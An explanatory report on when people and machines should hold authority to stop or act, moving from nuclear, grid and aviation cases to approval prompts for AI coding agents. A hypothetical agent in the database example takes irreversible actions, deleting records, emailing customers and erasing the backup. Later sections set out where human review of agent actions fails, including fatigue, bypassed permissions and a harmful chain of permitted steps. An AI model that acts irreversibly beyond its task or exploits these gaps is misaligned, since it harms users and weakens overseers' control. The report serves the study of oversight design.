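Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically after about 8 seconds. The relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The control-room light showed only whether the valve had received a command, so when the light went out, the operators believed the valve had closed.

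After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency cooling pumps, which injected around 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that uses a cushion of steam to control the pressure. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure. The level was rising, so they concluded that the system had too much water. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operators shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

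The system was losing water even though the pressuriser tank was filling. The stuck valve was at the top of the tank, so water surged into the tank on its way to the leak, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed in more.

The pressure was a better clue. At the normal pressure of around 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), water boils at about 645°F. At 1,350 psi it boils at about 580°F, which was close to the coolant's temperature at that point. The operators had instruments for both pressure and temperature, but had to combine the readings themselves while more than a hundred alarms were going off.

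Nobody closed the backup valve that isolated the leak until 2 hours and 22 minutes after the accident began. By then the system had lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its total. The leak averaged about 225 gallons a minute, far less than the emergency pumps were supplying before the operators throttled them. About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on through the early stages. The average leak rate is consistent with that conclusion, though the rate changed over time.

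The operators had the authority to override the pumps, a working control for doing so, and more than two hours to change their minds, but they did not have effective control because they misunderstood what the plant was doing.

A stricter rule about completing protective actions might not have helped, because emergency cooling is complete when the core no longer needs it, and the operators thought it no longer did. Completion is clearer for a trip that closes a valve, which is complete when the valve is closed.

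A similar accident had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and operators also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at low power, and they isolated the leak after about 20 minutes, so little harm resulted. The crew at Three Mile Island did not learn the lesson from that accident, just as the next Lion Air crew did not learn what was discovered on the earlier flight.

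After the accident, the NRC sought changes to emergency procedures and operator training, and its action plan included a review of the Davis-Besse event. It also told plants of the same type to keep the emergency cooling running until specific conditions were met, such as the coolant being at least 50°F below its boiling point. This seems better than forbidding operators to stop the pumps, because it leaves them in control but replaces a vague judgement about whether there is enough water with one they can check.

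Some newer designs are meant to require less of the operator. According to an NRC safety evaluation, the applicant for a BWRX-300, a small reactor that relies heavily on passive cooling, claims that the reactor needs no operator action for 72 hours in the accidents it is designed to withstand.

### When the machine is wrong

Operators sometimes have to act when an automatic system fails to. In February 1983, the automatic reactor shutdown failed twice in three days at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The protection system sent the signal to shut down, but the two breakers that should have cut power to the control rods did not open. The NRC's *Issue 75* traces both failures to worn relays that plant staff had not maintained properly.

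Both times, an operator shut the reactor down by hand. The manual control worked because it also opened the breakers through a second device, separate from the worn relays. If it had only repeated the automatic signal through the same relays, the operator's decision might have made no difference.

At Salem, the operators could see that the reactor should have tripped and had not, and an unnecessary manual trip would have done little harm. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to know how much water was in a system they could not see into, and their action removed a layer of protection. It is therefore reasonable to make a trip easy to start by hand and harder to stop.

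Still, it is unsafe to assume that automatically disconnecting equipment is always harmless. On 14 August 2003, a protective relay disconnected the overloaded Sammis–Star transmission line in Ohio because its high current and low voltage matched the relay's settings for a short circuit, although there was none. Power shifted to other lines, many of which tripped in turn, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The grid was already in trouble, so the Sammis–Star trip was not the only cause.

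Emergency cooling can also start by mistake in a healthy reactor. If it continues too long, it can fill the pressuriser and force water through relief valves, which may then stick open. Operators need to be able to stop it, so a complete ban on interruption would create its own hazard.

### Resetting after a trip

Resetting a tripped plant allows it to run again, so the person who resets it should know why it tripped. Guidance titled *Resetting Protective Devices* recommends finding, understanding and correcting the cause first.

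At the Salem nuclear plant, an operator tripped the reactor at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so staff did not realise that the automatic trip had failed. They restarted the plant without fixing the fault. Three days later the automatic trip failed again, and about 30 seconds passed before the operator shut the reactor down. Investigators discovered the first failure only after the second.

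A latch would not have detected this, because it confirms only that someone deliberately pressed reset. The useful safeguard is to compare, after each trip, what the protection system did with what it should have done.

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Its 2016 edition requires these systems to hold the process in a safe state until someone initiates a reset, unless the written safety requirements specify otherwise. The exception allows an automatic restart where that is safe, but the designer has to justify it in advance.

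### Bypassing a trip

A bypass stops a protective function from acting, usually so that staff can test an instrument or start up the plant. A low-pressure trip, for example, would otherwise prevent a cold plant from starting, because its pressure is always low.

Even a short bypass can add a lot of risk. In the earlier example, the alarm and the trip fail together in 1 case in 1,000. With the trip bypassed, the operator is the only layer left and fails in 1 case in 10, so the risk is 100 times higher while the bypass lasts. Bypassing the trip for 1% of the year, less than four days, roughly doubles the risk for the whole year.

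IEC 61511 requires controls on who can apply a bypass, such as a key or password. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has established that other measures make up for the missing protection, and the bypass must have a time limit. The NRC guidance similarly restricts access to qualified staff who have the control-room operator's permission. The system removes a start-up bypass automatically, without operator action, when the plant reaches conditions that need the protection.

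Staff must also be able to see that a bypass is on. At Three Mile Island, the pumps for a different backup system, emergency feedwater, started automatically but could not deliver water because someone had left two valves closed. The operators took about eight minutes to notice. According to the NRC's review guidance, US rules prompted by the accident require an automatic indication when a safety system is bypassed or inoperable.

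Sometimes bypassing an automatic trip makes a plant safer. An emergency diesel generator can have trips that stop the engine if, for example, its cooling water gets too hot. This protects an expensive engine during an ordinary test, but during an accident, supplying the reactor with electricity may matter more. Designers can therefore block some of these trips in an emergency, on the grounds that a needless stop would then do more harm than a late one. The NRC notes that a blocked trip still sounds an alarm in the control room, and that its guidance requires enough time for an operator to respond.

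### Four ways to stop

People often call any control that halts a machine a stop button, but the effects vary a lot.

| Control | What it does to the process | Who may resume | What restarting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends the hazardous operation as quickly as is safe | A person releases the stop, and then someone gives a separate start command | Often a full restart, and sometimes spoiled material |
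| Cancel | Abandons the current operation but leaves the machine ready | The operator, with a new command | The work already done on that operation |
| Temporary suspension | Holds the operation partway and keeps its settings | The operator, or the machine when a timer or condition allows | Little, if the process can wait |
| Manual takeover | Continues the process under a person's control | The operator, by handing control back | No restart, but it takes constant attention |

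An emergency stop on a machine either cuts the power at once or brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Cutting the power at once isn't always safest, because a heavy spinning drum, for example, may stop sooner if its motor brakes it first.

Returning to automatic control after a manual takeover can also cause a sudden change. If an operator has been holding a valve 40% open while the automatic controller calculates that it should be 70% open, the valve may jump when the controller takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the controller track the operator's setting during manual control.

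A suspend control suits only processes that can stop for a while without harm. A conveyor belt can stand still for ten minutes, but a pause button that stopped the stirring and cooling during a runaway chemical reaction would make the reaction worse.

### A pause that ends by itself

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people avoid the emergency stop button when it leads to a costly interruption and a slow restart, and instead let the process run or find an unofficial way around the problem. Herrmann, of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, posted the paper in July 2026 as a preprint of a book chapter.

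Suppose a worker suspects that a production line has a fault that would cause $1 million of damage, and that stopping and restarting the line costs $50,000. On cost alone, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 5%. A pause that costs $2,000 and gives the worker enough time to find the fault is worthwhile above 0.2%. A worker who thinks the chance of a fault is 1% would therefore pause the line but not stop it. Workers may be even more reluctant to stop the line, because they can expect blame for a needless shutdown.

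Herrmann proposes an "intervention button" as a third option between shutting automation down and letting it carry on. The button would interrupt the automation for a limited time, while the system stayed active in the background, ready to resume. One of his examples is emergency braking in trucks. The system can brake needlessly when cars merge close in front, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. A temporary interruption would end after a set time, and the driver would get a signal that the system was on again.

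He also sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. At the lowest level, a person pauses the automation and decides when it should resume. Higher levels include taking over the task, changing a threshold to suit the current situation, experimenting to see how the system responds, and managing effects on other processes.

For example, a plant operator receives a warning that a pump will fail. With a spare pump ready, she ignores the warning for now to see whether the prediction is right. She could also raise the warning threshold, after checking against past cases that the new setting would still have caught the real failures. These are sensible ways to learn how far to trust a prediction, but they are riskier with an alarm that protects against a fast hazard. In the pressure example, raising the alarm from 12 to 13 bar would halve the operator's time to respond,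 from 10 minutes to 5. Temporarily changing a threshold is a partial bypass and needs the same controls as a full one.

Herrmann supports his argument with examples but does not test it. He gives no data on how often people avoid emergency stops because of the restart, or on whether a temporary pause makes them intervene sooner. He derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, and acknowledges that he did no empirical work of his own to support them. He knows of individual features that work this way, such as the party mode on a heating system, but no complete interface.

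He explains that experiments are difficult because the problems are rare and hard to reproduce. That is true of real plants, but a simulator could present the same fault to operators with and without a pause button, much as Olson and Sarter did with pilots. Plants that add a pause could also compare their records of stops and workarounds from before and after the change. The claim about restart costs is plausible but has not yet been tested.

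### The danger of resuming automatically

A machine that resumes by itself after a pause can injure someone who expects it to stay stopped. A worker might pause a conveyor for five minutes to clear a jam and still have a hand in it when it restarts. Someone who arrives during the pause might not know that it is temporary.

Herrmann recognises part of this problem. He wants the interface to show both the person who started an intervention and everyone else affected when it begins and ends, and he warns of the risk if others don't know whether it is still active. He also claims that users cannot forget to return the system to normal because it returns by itself, which solves the truck driver's problem but creates the conveyor worker's.

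A timer that ends the pause automatically suits the truck much better than the conveyor. The truck driver has suspended a protection, so if the driver forgets about it, resuming makes the truck safer. Restarting the conveyor brings back a hazard, so it should stay still until someone has checked that it is clear and deliberately started it. Plant rules follow the same pattern when they require start-up bypasses to be removed automatically but call for a deliberate reset after a trip.

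Automatic resumption can be reasonable if the machine can reliably detect that the danger has gone. ManualsHive's *Chapter 2*, from a mobile robot's manual, describes how the robot cuts power to its motors and applies its brakes when its safety lasers detect an obstacle, then continues along its path if the obstacle moves away. After someone presses the emergency stop, however, the robot needs a manual step before it can move again. The distinction makes sense because the lasers can detect that an obstacle has gone, but not why a person pressed the button.

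A suspended protection can resume at a bad moment. If a technician is still testing a pressure sensor when its bypass expires, the test signal could trip the whole plant. An alarm a few minutes before the bypass expires would give the technician time to finish or ask for an extension, though a plant that routinely grants extensions will end up with a permanent bypass.

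## Choosing between the two designs

Plant designers let an automatic shutdown system act first because an operator who wrongly blocks a shutdown can do far more harm than a needless shutdown would. In aircraft and cars, the harms from wrongly blocking an action and from acting needlessly are often closer in size, and engineers have long disagreed about whether a machine should ever act without a person's approval.

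### The principle of final authority

Billings and fellow researcher David Woods promoted the principle of human-centred automation, which says that the human operator keeps final authority. A strict reading of this principle rules out both notify-then-act and act-then-interrupt.

There are good reasons for the principle. Faulty hardware, software errors and bad data can lead a computer to the wrong decision, as a single bad sensor did on the 737 MAX. The law also tends to hold the person responsible for the outcome. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, for instance, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. It seems unfair to blame someone for an action they had no power to refuse. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports Pritchett's concern that aviation rules already leave a gap between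 authority and responsibility.

In a 1988 passage that Inagaki quotes, William Rouse, who worked on computer aids for pilots, argued that people need help most when they are overloaded, which is also when they are least able to instruct a machine or check its work. Someone with enough attention to spare for supervising the aid could probably do the task without it. Rouse concluded that the machine may sometimes have to step in without being told to.

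Experiments that Inagaki summarises give some support to each side. In one, people managed a set of resources more efficiently when they could choose whether to hand another task to the automation. But a second found that letting the computer choose might be better when workload changes suddenly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to.

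A mid-air collision over southern Germany on 1 July 2002 shows the danger of leaving the final decision to humans. TCAS instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb, but it could not make either crew comply. Both crews descended, the second because an air traffic controller had told them to.

A machine can also have some authority without overruling anyone. When a ground proximity warning sounded just before the 1995 crash near Cali, the pilots applied full thrust to climb but left the speed brakes extended. They had deployed these panels, which slow the aircraft, earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract them automatically could have prevented the crash. A pilot is unlikely to want full thrust and speed brakes together, so the machine would have been carrying out the crew's latest intention.

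### An engine-failure alert during takeoff

Inagaki tried to settle the question mathematically for one decision, whether to abort a takeoff when an alert indicates that an engine has failed. The aircraft is accelerating along the runway, and the pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and, if aborting, start to slow down.

The standard rule for an engine failure during takeoff depends on a speed called V1, which the crew works out beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. Below V1, the pilot should abort. From V1 upwards, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off on the remaining engine and then make an emergency landing.

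The sensor behind the alert can be wrong, and the pilot can misjudge whether it is. The pilot can also hesitate, unable to say either way. A burst tyre or a bird strike, for example, may feel much like an engine failure. Inagaki considers two policies for a pilot in doubt, one of trusting the alert and one of distrusting it. He counts three kinds of loss:

- The pilot wrongly continues, and has to dump fuel and make an emergency landing.
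- The pilot aborts a takeoff that was safe to continue.
- The pilot aborts above V1, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway.

He then compares the expected loss when an automated system decides with the expected loss when a pilot following each policy decides. The table ranks the results from lowest loss to highest, though ties are possible. The times are added for illustration, assuming that a machine takes 0.25 seconds to start an abort, a decisive pilot 1 second and a hesitant pilot 3 seconds.

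| Phase | When the alert comes | Illustrative time before V1 | Order of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far below V1 | More than 3 s | Distrustful pilot, trustful pilot, machine |
| 2 | Near V1, but a pilot who doesn't hesitate can still abort in time | 3 to 1 s | Distrustful pilot ahead of trustful pilot, with no fixed place for the machine |
| 3 | Almost at V1, when only the machine can abort in time | 1 to 0.25 s | The same as in phase 2 |
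| 4 | Almost at V1, when neither can abort in time | Less than 0.25 s | Machine, distrustful pilot, trustful pilot |

An aircraft accelerating at 2 m/s² gains about 4 knots a second, so in this example phases 2 to 4 all fall within the last 12 knots before V1.

Far below V1, the pilot should decide, even if they may be slow or mistaken, presumably because a machine that acts on every alert also aborts for every false one, while a pilot can recognise some false alerts. In phase 4, it is too late to stop, so continuing is right whether or not the engine has failed. The machine continues at once, but a pilot who hesitates and then trusts the alert may try to stop. If V1 is 75 m/s (146 knots) and the aircraft accelerates at 2 m/s² and can brake at 3 m/s², an abort that starts 2 seconds after V1 needs about 260 metres more runway than one that starts at V1.

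In phases 2 and 3, the best choice depends on details such as how often the alert is false, how often the pilot hesitates and how much harm each mistake does. A veto window would not help much in these phases, because the machine would have to wait for a pilot who has about a second to respond.

It is surprising that distrusting the alert does better far below V1. An aircraft that loses an engine at low speed and continues the takeoff may never get airborne, and the three losses do not include that outcome. Including it might make the distrustful policy look worse, but would not affect the result for phase 4.

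### Telling the pilot what to do

Part of the problem in phase 4 is the wording of the alert. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies while the aircraft is still accelerating. Inagaki showed that if the display said "Go" or "Abort" instead, a pilot with full authority could in theory do as well as the machine in phase 4.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found experimentally that messages advising pilots what to do, such as "Abort", worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. But "Abort" can be correct at one moment and dangerous a second later. They argued that this rapid change could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves, and proposed a display that makes the problem visible.

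NASA had already developed a display with a similar purpose. According to Flight Safety Digest (1994), it continually predicted where on the runway the aircraft could brake to a stop and showed explicit go/no-go advice.

The same three researchers also tested who should have authority, using a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. They varied the display, the phase when the alert came and the control mode. In manual mode, the pilot had full authority. In the other mode, which they called situation-adaptive autonomy, the computer could take over and continue the takeoff if it calculated that a person could no longer start to abort before V1. Inagaki reports that the explicit messages helped people decide correctly, but some takeoffs in manual mode still ended in overruns, while none did in the adaptive mode.

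Inagaki's account does not give the number of participants or overruns, so the zero overruns in the adaptive mode are hard to interpret. If there were 100 takeoffs in that mode, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The result also follows partly from the design, because these overruns come from aborting too late, which the computer was meant to prevent. The more informative finding is that people sometimes overran the runway even when shown the right instruction.

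The test also leaves out the rare case in which continuing is the mistake. In 2017, an MD-83 airliner taking off from Willow Run Airport in Michigan could not lift its nose because one of its elevators had jammed. The captain aborted above V1 and the aircraft ran off the runway, but everyone on board survived. A computer that took over at V1 to enforce the standard rule would have needed to detect that the aircraft could not fly.

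### Closing a valve in a nuclear plant

A takeoff leaves almost no time for a veto window, but many industrial actions leave enough. In *Operator's situation awareness under different levels of automation*, Furukawa, Inagaki and Niwa (2000) developed a method for comparing levels of automation by simulating a nuclear plant's operators. In a 2001 study, which Inagaki summarises, they examined the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube. These tubes carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor through a separate circuit of water, which boils to drive the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into that circuit.

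One part of the seven-step procedure is to stop the flow through a particular pipe. Someone or something has to send the command to close a valve, move the valve, check its position and so on. The researchers simulated this sequence many times at levels 5, 6 and 7, with different assumptions about how reliable the people and the automation were.

Level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto the action, gave the shortest expected time to finish. Level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the operator, gave the lowest mental workload.

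The design with a built-in wait was faster than the one without, possibly because undoing a wrong action takes much longer than preventing it. For example, if the veto window adds 5 seconds to every action and reversing a mistake takes 5 minutes, the window saves time when operators veto a wrong action more than once in every 60. This explanation is a guess, and the ranking could change with the assumed reliability. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that act-then-interrupt is faster.

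The two rankings also don't identify a single best design. An operator with one valve to close might prefer the faster design, while an operator dealing with a dozen other alarms might need the design that demands less attention.

### When the machine can be wrong

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares warning a driver with braking automatically when the computer can make mistakes. The warning leaves the braking to the driver, so it is closer to level 4 than to a veto window, but the comparison still shows the benefits and risks of acting first.

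Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the driver has not reacted. To prevent a collision, the computer has to recognise the danger and recognise that the driver is doing nothing. If it only gives a warning, the driver also has to respond:

$$P_{\text{action}} = P(\text{danger recognised}) \times P(\text{inaction recognised})$$

$$P_{\text{warning}} = P_{\text{action}} \times P(\text{driver responds})$$

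With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7, automatic braking prevents 93% of these collisions and the warning prevents 65%. Braking can never do worse than the warning on this measure, because the warning needs everything that braking needs and also a response from the driver.

Acting first prevents more accidents than warning first, but a false activation does more harm when the car brakes than when it only warns the driver. False activations are equally common in both designs, because the same judgement triggers the warning and the braking.

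### Comparing the expected losses

A simple model can compare notify-then-act and act-then-interrupt on the same scale. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the machine's action is right | Varies |
| *D* | Cost of delaying a right action during the veto window | 2 |
| *v* | Chance that a person mistakenly overrides a right action | 0.01 |
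| *M* | Cost of losing a right action | 100 |
| *q* | Chance that a person vetoes a wrong action | 0.8 |
| *H* | Full harm from a wrong action | 50 |
| *h* | Average harm from a wrong action that starts at once but that a person can interrupt | 20 |

If the machine gives a warning first, every right action costs a delay, and a few are lost to mistaken vetoes. Wrong actions do their full harm whenever nobody vetoes them:

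$$L_{\text{warn}} = p(D + vM) + (1-p)(1-q)H$$

If the machine acts first, there is no delay, but every wrong action does some harm:

$$L_{\text{act}} = pvM + (1-p)h$$

The mistaken overrides, *vM*, appear in both formulas and cancel out. Acting first has the lower expected loss when

$$pD > (1-p)\,[\,h - (1-q)H\,]$$

The left side is what the machine saves by not waiting. The bracket on the right is the extra harm a wrong action does when it starts without a veto window. With the values in the table, the bracket equals 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 10, so acting first is better when *p* is above 10/12, or about 0.83.

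| Case | Acting first wins when *p* is above | Loss from warning first at *p* = 0.9 | Loss from acting first at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the table above | 0.83 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Interruption cannot reduce the harm (*h* = 50) | 0.95 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Delay is very costly (*D* = 30) | 0.25 | 28.9 | 2.9 |

A missile launch resembles the second case, since an operator who objects a second after firing may be too late to change anything. The machine should therefore warn first unless it is almost certainly right. Emergency braking and descending after a loss of cabin pressure are closer to the third case, where acting first makes sense even if the machine is usually wrong. If interruption is so effective that the bracket is zero or less, acting first is better at any value of *p*.

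In the simulation of the three braking schemes, *p* was 1, so immediate braking was bound to come out ahead.

Confusing *p* with the accuracy of the sensor can lead to overestimating it. Suppose a car assesses a million traffic situations, of which 100 call for emergency braking. It recognises 95 of those, and also brakes in 1 in 100,000 of the safe situations, or about 10 times. Then *p* is 95/105, or 0.90. For a second car that brakes in 1 in 10,000 safe situations but is otherwise the same, *p* is 0.49. Both cars are right in well over 99.9% of situations, but under the first set of values, the car with a *p* of 0.90 should act at once and the car with a *p* of 0.49 should give a warning.

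Warning first is less attractive when people are inattentive. The value *h* = 20 could arise if people interrupt 75% of wrong actions, each of which has done 10 units of harm by then, and the rest do the full 50. Suppose instead that people catch only 55% of wrong actions in either design, the share of routing errors that pilots caught in Hahn and Hansman's experiment. Then *h* rises to 28, but the harm that gets past the veto rises more, from 10 to 22.5. Warning first now prevents less extra harm but still delays every right action, so the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.73.

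### What the comparison leaves out

The assumption that people mistakenly override right actions equally often in both designs may easily fail. After many nuisance warnings, people might veto 5% of right actions while interrupting only 1%. The threshold would then drop from 0.83 to about 0.63. But if unannounced actions startle people into stopping 5% of right actions, and they veto only 1% when warned, warning first is better at every value of *p*. A difference of four percentage points can reverse the choice, and designers will seldom know these rates that precisely before people have used the system.

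The model also treats the length of the veto window as fixed. A longer window lets people stop more wrong actions but delays every right one. Suppose the delay does 2 units of harm with a 5-second window and 4 units with a 10-second window. In the first illustrative distribution of response times, the extra 5 seconds allow about 8% more people to respond, which prevents roughly 4 units of harm for each wrong action if they all understand it. The longer window is then worthwhile only if *p* is below about two-thirds.

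An average loss also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 50,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 50, but an airline or a hospital would not treat them alike. The model doesn't account for who bears the loss either. When a car brakes needlessly, much of the harm may fall on the people in the car behind, who were not warned and could not interrupt the braking.

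The largest omission is how people change their behaviour in response to the design. They may pay less attention because the machine usually works, or switch it off because they dislike it. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) points out that people might not accept a machine that takes authority in an emergency, even where safety requires it.

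Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to. Drivers were less willing to accept one that blocked their steering when they tried to change lanes in front of a faster vehicle, although blocking prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer made no errors, so drivers of real cars would have more cause to object.

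A possible compromise is to make the steering wheel stiffer without locking it. A driver who is sure can then override the system by steering harder, so a mistaken intervention makes the manoeuvre more difficult but doesn't prevent it. This design prevents fewer accidents than locking the wheel, because some of the drivers who override the system will be wrong.

When authority depends on the situation, as in the takeoff experiment, the person also has to know who is in charge. Inagaki warns that an operator who slightly misunderstands the conditions for a handover will be surprised when the machine takes over, or when it doesn't. He also cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and performance suffered when the cycles were too short. During a takeoff, authority changes at a speed the crew has worked out in advance,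 but drivers have no such number for when a car will brake without waiting for them to act.

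## Approval prompts and interruption in AI software agents

An AI software agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It can ask a person for approval before each action, or keep working while the person watches and stops it if something goes wrong. Many coding agents let the user switch between the two.

Approval prompts are a form of management by consent, in which the agent asks before it acts. The prompt has no countdown, and silence does not count as approval, so if the user is away, the agent waits until they return. An agent that works continuously acts without asking first, and the user can interrupt it.

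### Cleaning up a database

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to "clean up inactive customers". The agent takes this to mean customers whose records haven't changed for five years. That is a mistake, because a customer who buys something every week but never moves house also has an old record. The table shows the agent's steps if it doesn't stop to ask, with invented timings.

| Step | Starts at | Can it be undone? |
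|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the matching records | 0 s | There is nothing to undo |
| 2. Copy them to a backup file | 5 s | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| 3. Delete them from the database | 15 s | Yes, while the backup exists |
| 4. Email the customers that their accounts are closed | 20 s | No |
| 5. Delete the backup to save space | 50 s | No, and now step 3 can't be undone either |

With approval prompts, the manager decides five times. At step 3 the prompt might show the full command, `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_updated < '2021-01-01'`, but the manager can spot the mistake only if they know what `last_updated` records. A manager who knows can refuse before losing any data, while one who doesn't will probably approve the deletion and then the emails, which go to the same list.

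Without approval prompts, the job takes about a minute. A manager who stops the agent after 30 seconds can restore the records but can't recall the emails already sent. After a minute, the records can't be restored either.

Step 5 makes the deletion of the customers permanent, though it looks like harmless tidying. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends partly on the other steps.

A designer can also delay the irreversible step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution. Here, the agent could mark the customers as inactive for 30 days and save the emails as drafts, so the manager could still correct the mistake the next morning.

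### How people supervise agents in practice

Much of the usage data comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and measures interruptions per turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
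|---|---|---|
| Sessions that run without any manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Turns may last longer when people hand over bigger tasks, which leaves more time to interrupt, so a higher rate of interruptions per turn doesn't prove closer attention. The users in the data had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

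Users often interrupt for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 1 in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long.

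Users approve 93% of the actions Claude Code asks to take, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates could reflect careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were fine. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they review plans more carefully, though a rejection may only be a request for changes.

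Approval fatigue occurs when people stop paying close attention to repeated prompts. Clearer evidence of it is that many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a language-model classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

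All these figures describe one company's customers, and the detailed ones come mostly from software work. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the sessions in the autonomy study, so Claude classified them. Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, so it has an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These types included reading secrets and running destructive commands. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to approve actions this way (61%, compared with 67% of other developers). Those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review approval requests less closely.

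In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They most often stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and some may have understated habits they knew to be careless.

### Whether reviewers catch harmful actions

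Usage data can't show how many harmful actions people miss, because nobody knows how many there were. Experimenters can find out by planting them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

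The low overall rate probably exaggerates the problem, since the testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. The decline during the session is more informative because the stakes were equally low throughout, though ordinary tiredness could explain part of it.

A smaller experiment tested what the prompt should contain. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Many of the harmful requests were harmful only because of an earlier step. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the final request looks fine.

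Each group of 20 people used a different display:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

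The last display shows, for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and links that statement to the relevant log entries. Its improvement over the full log could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The larger gap between the first and last displays is more convincing, although the experiment was not preregistered.

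These reviewers had far more reason for suspicion than a developer at work, because half the requests were harmful. With a short description, they still approved more than half of the harmful ones. At the median speeds, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the better display, which showed the consequences.

Most prompts in real products are closer to the first two rows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), these prompts mostly show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 uninformative prompts. One such prompt was `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

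### Supervising a long run

With a stop button, the person must decide when to check on the agent. In a preliminary study in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes, either at the end of the task or at intermediate points chosen by a model. The intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

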